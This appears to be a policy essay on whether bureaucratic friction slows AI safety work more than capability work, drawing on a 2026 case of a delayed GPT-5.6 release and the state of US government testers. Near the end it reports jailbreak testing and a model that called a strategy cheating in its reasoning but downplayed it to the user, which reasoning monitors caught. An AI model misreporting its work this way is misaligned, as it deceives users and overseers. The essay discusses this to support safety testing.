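A national project could slow down because clearances, purchases and approvals took longer, even if no one decided to pause. Some people who worry about AI's dangers expect centralization to slow capability work a great deal, and they regard the extra time as a major argument for centralizing.

Tom Davidson calls that view reasonable but doesn't share it. His note with Rose Hadshar treats bureaucracy as a drawback of a merger. He objects to bureaucracy that slows work indiscriminately and makes people less competent, because he thinks reducing the risk will depend on competent people doing the most important work first. Much of the disagreement is about whether friction would slow safety work as much as capability work.

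### How much safety work fits into a longer wait

Suppose that friction multiplies the pace of capability work by a and the pace of safety work by b. A capability that was T years away now takes T/a years. By then, safety researchers have finished as much work as they would normally do in

b × T / a

years. Without friction they would have finished T years' worth, so friction changes the total by a factor of b/a. For a capability three years away and an a of 0.6, the wait becomes five years.

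| Pace of safety work (b) | Safety work finished when the capability arrives | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 years' worth | A third less |
| 0.6 | 3 years' worth | None |
| 0.8 | 4 years' worth | A third more |

To account for Davidson's point about competence, b has to measure useful work rather than hours. If managers have safety staff test the wrong things, b falls even if everyone stays in their job.

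People outside the project, such as other governments or companies that fix software flaws, would have five years to prepare instead of three if the friction didn't touch them. If a share w of all safety work happens outside and continues at full speed, the total changes by a factor of

(w + (1 − w) × b) / a

Even if b is 0.4, the extra time makes up for the loss as long as at least a third of the work happens outside. But secrecy would tend to shrink that share, since outsiders need to be able to use a model to study it.

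A close rival greatly weakens the case for friction. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their normal pace. They reach the capability after three and a half years, when the slowed American project still needs 18 months. With b at 0.6, American safety researchers have by then done 2.1 years' worth of work instead of three. They would break even only if b were about 0.86, meaning friction slowed their work by only about 14 percent.

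### What the two kinds of work need

Safety testing needs far fewer chips than capability work. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of A100 time on automated attacks against the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 models, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). An A100 is an older Nvidia chip, about a third as fast as an H100, and all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could together have done this in under ten minutes. Slower chip purchases would therefore hurt training much more than testing, though some safety research also involves training large models.

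Safety researchers depend more than capability researchers on getting the newest models promptly. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and outside testers wait two months for access. The testers then have four months to study each model before the next one is finished. If friction lengthens the cycle to ten months but the wait stays at two, they have eight months. If the wait also grows to eight months, as it could if testers needed top secret clearances, they have only two months, half as much time as before the slowdown.

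Contracting delays and limits on publication could also slow safety work more than capability work. A project can buy most of its chips through a few large orders, but it may need separate agreements with many small groups of testers. Capability researchers in a merged project could share results internally, but a safety finding is worth less if nobody outside can check it.

| Friction | Likely effect on capability work | Likely effect on safety work |
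|---|---|---|
| Slow chip purchases | Large | Small for testing, larger for some research |
| Clearances and compartments | Large at first | Large, and may exclude outside reviewers permanently |
| Slow contracting | Moderate | Large for small specialist groups |
| Limits on publication | Small inside a merged project | Large |
| Review before release | Small, because training can continue | May add testing time |

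These entries are judgments. They suggest that b could easily be lower than a in a secretive project, and that pre-release review is the friction most likely to favor safety.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

The voluntary 30-day review that Trump ordered in June 2026 is an example. The review comes before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The National Security Agency runs classified tests as part of the scheme (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September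 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before any of this was in place. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit the release to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, referring to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are good at cyberattacks. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

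According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June with around 20 organizations. It released the models to everyone on 9 July, a delay of 13 days.

The request was less voluntary than it sounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But earlier that month another government order had led Anthropic to switch off its best models, which gave OpenAI a good reason to agree.

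The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran additional tests on GPT-5.6 around this time while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' source. Four private teams had also been trying to break the model's safeguards since 3 June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The delay gave the teams 36 days before the public launch instead of 23, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

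The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the safeguards over several rounds. In every round, often within hours, its testers found "universal jailbreaks", which get around the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

It is hard to say how much of this the delay made possible. OpenAI gives no dates for the British rounds, and its outside testing had begun before the government intervened. On one of OpenAI's own tests, the system for detecting dangerous cyber content caught 81.6 percent of cases at the preview and 80.6 percent at the full launch. Fixes for particular jailbreaks might not show up in that test, so the safeguards may still have improved.

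The process also hurt safety. OpenAI complained that it keeps the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others. The company says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out real attacks, and that defenders' opportunity to get ahead may shrink as models improve. Early access for selected partners deals with part of this problem, but only if it reaches the right ones. IFP found that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release.

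The delay probably had little effect on capability progress, because the models were already finished and there is no public evidence that OpenAI stopped training their successors. Delaying release is therefore a reasonable tool against misuse by the public, but it does almost nothing about dangers inside the company, where the model already exists, and provides hardly any extra time before the next one.

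The order against Anthropic was much blunter. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days until Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Outside researchers who relied on ordinary access lost it like everyone else. CAISI appears to have tested the model just before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* finds that its results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers.

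### The government's own testers

CAISI is small and has had a difficult year. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's because it also counts a loan that brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

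IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Most of this would go to staff, since IFP budgets about $350,000 per employee, including overhead, and sets compute at only 8 percent of staff and overhead costs. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, so it wants CAISI to grow somewhat.

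CAISI had problems besides money. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking officials to let the center publish its research, and Representative Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary about the missing leadership and the end of reports on Chinese models.

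Some of the center's work with partners is still published. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the center. (The extra S comes from the reference to super intelligence in the center's new name.) Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

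These troubles lowered b but left a roughly unchanged, because they didn't slow the AI companies' research. The effect on safety work as a whole was probably modest, since companies and private groups do most of it. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, but the halt on publication may explain some of that difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, from April, had included a section on CAISI's cyber tests.

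The Pentagon also weakened its testers while its purchasing stayed slow. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth called the functions he was cutting redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cuts reduced independent oversight more than testing itself.

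Bureaucracy may not give safety work the extra time some people expect, because officials in a hurry can cut the checks and keep the procurement rules. A program would then still wait for its contracts, but fewer people would look for the kind of fault that stopped the new GPS control system from replacing the old one.

### What companies let outsiders see

Private developers were meanwhile giving a few chosen groups more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay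 publication.

Deep access helps safety testers in practice. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, the British institute could read the model's full written reasoning. In that reasoning, the model sometimes described a strategy as cheating, but it played this down or left it out when reporting to the user. Monitors that could read the reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only the model's actions. The institute also got the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policies and saw how the safeguards classified each request, which real attackers could not see.

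METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is another example. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but after seeing examples missing from the public version, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

The companies decide who gets this access and can withdraw it, so it is a fragile basis for safety. A national project could make the access permanent by law, but its secrecy rules could also end it. The British institute would be especially likely to lose access because its staff work for another government. Exclusion isn't inevitable, since the United States let British scientists into Los Alamos. But one of them, Klaus Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union, which would probably make security officials more cautious.

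### When does delay help?

A delay helps most when it holds up the dangerous step and lets safety work continue. Suppose a capability is 36 months away. If the government holds back one large training run and this delays the capability by two months, safety researchers working at their normal speed finish about 6 percent more before it arrives than they would have with no delay. General friction that slows capability work to 90 percent of its normal speed and safety work to 80 percent delays the capability by four months, but safety researchers finish about 11 percent less.

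Testers also lose working time if they have to arrange access after a review begins. If clearances and contracts took three weeks, the 30-day window in Trump's order would leave only nine days for testing. The private teams testing GPT-5.6 already had access, so they lost none of their extra 13 days to arranging it.

Test results must be able to change what happens next. Under Operation Warp Speed, vaccine makers ran phase 3 trials despite intense time pressure, and the FDA could refuse authorization if a trial failed. By contrast, no one is required to act on CAISI's findings. A waiting period with no standard for passing could end while testers were still finding jailbreaks.

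Finally, the government can raise b without lowering a. IFP recommends $84 million for CAISI, which is about what American companies will invest in AI every 75 minutes in 2026, by Goldman Sachs' estimate. More money alone would not restore the center's freedom to publish or make officials act on its findings, but those changes would cost almost nothing.
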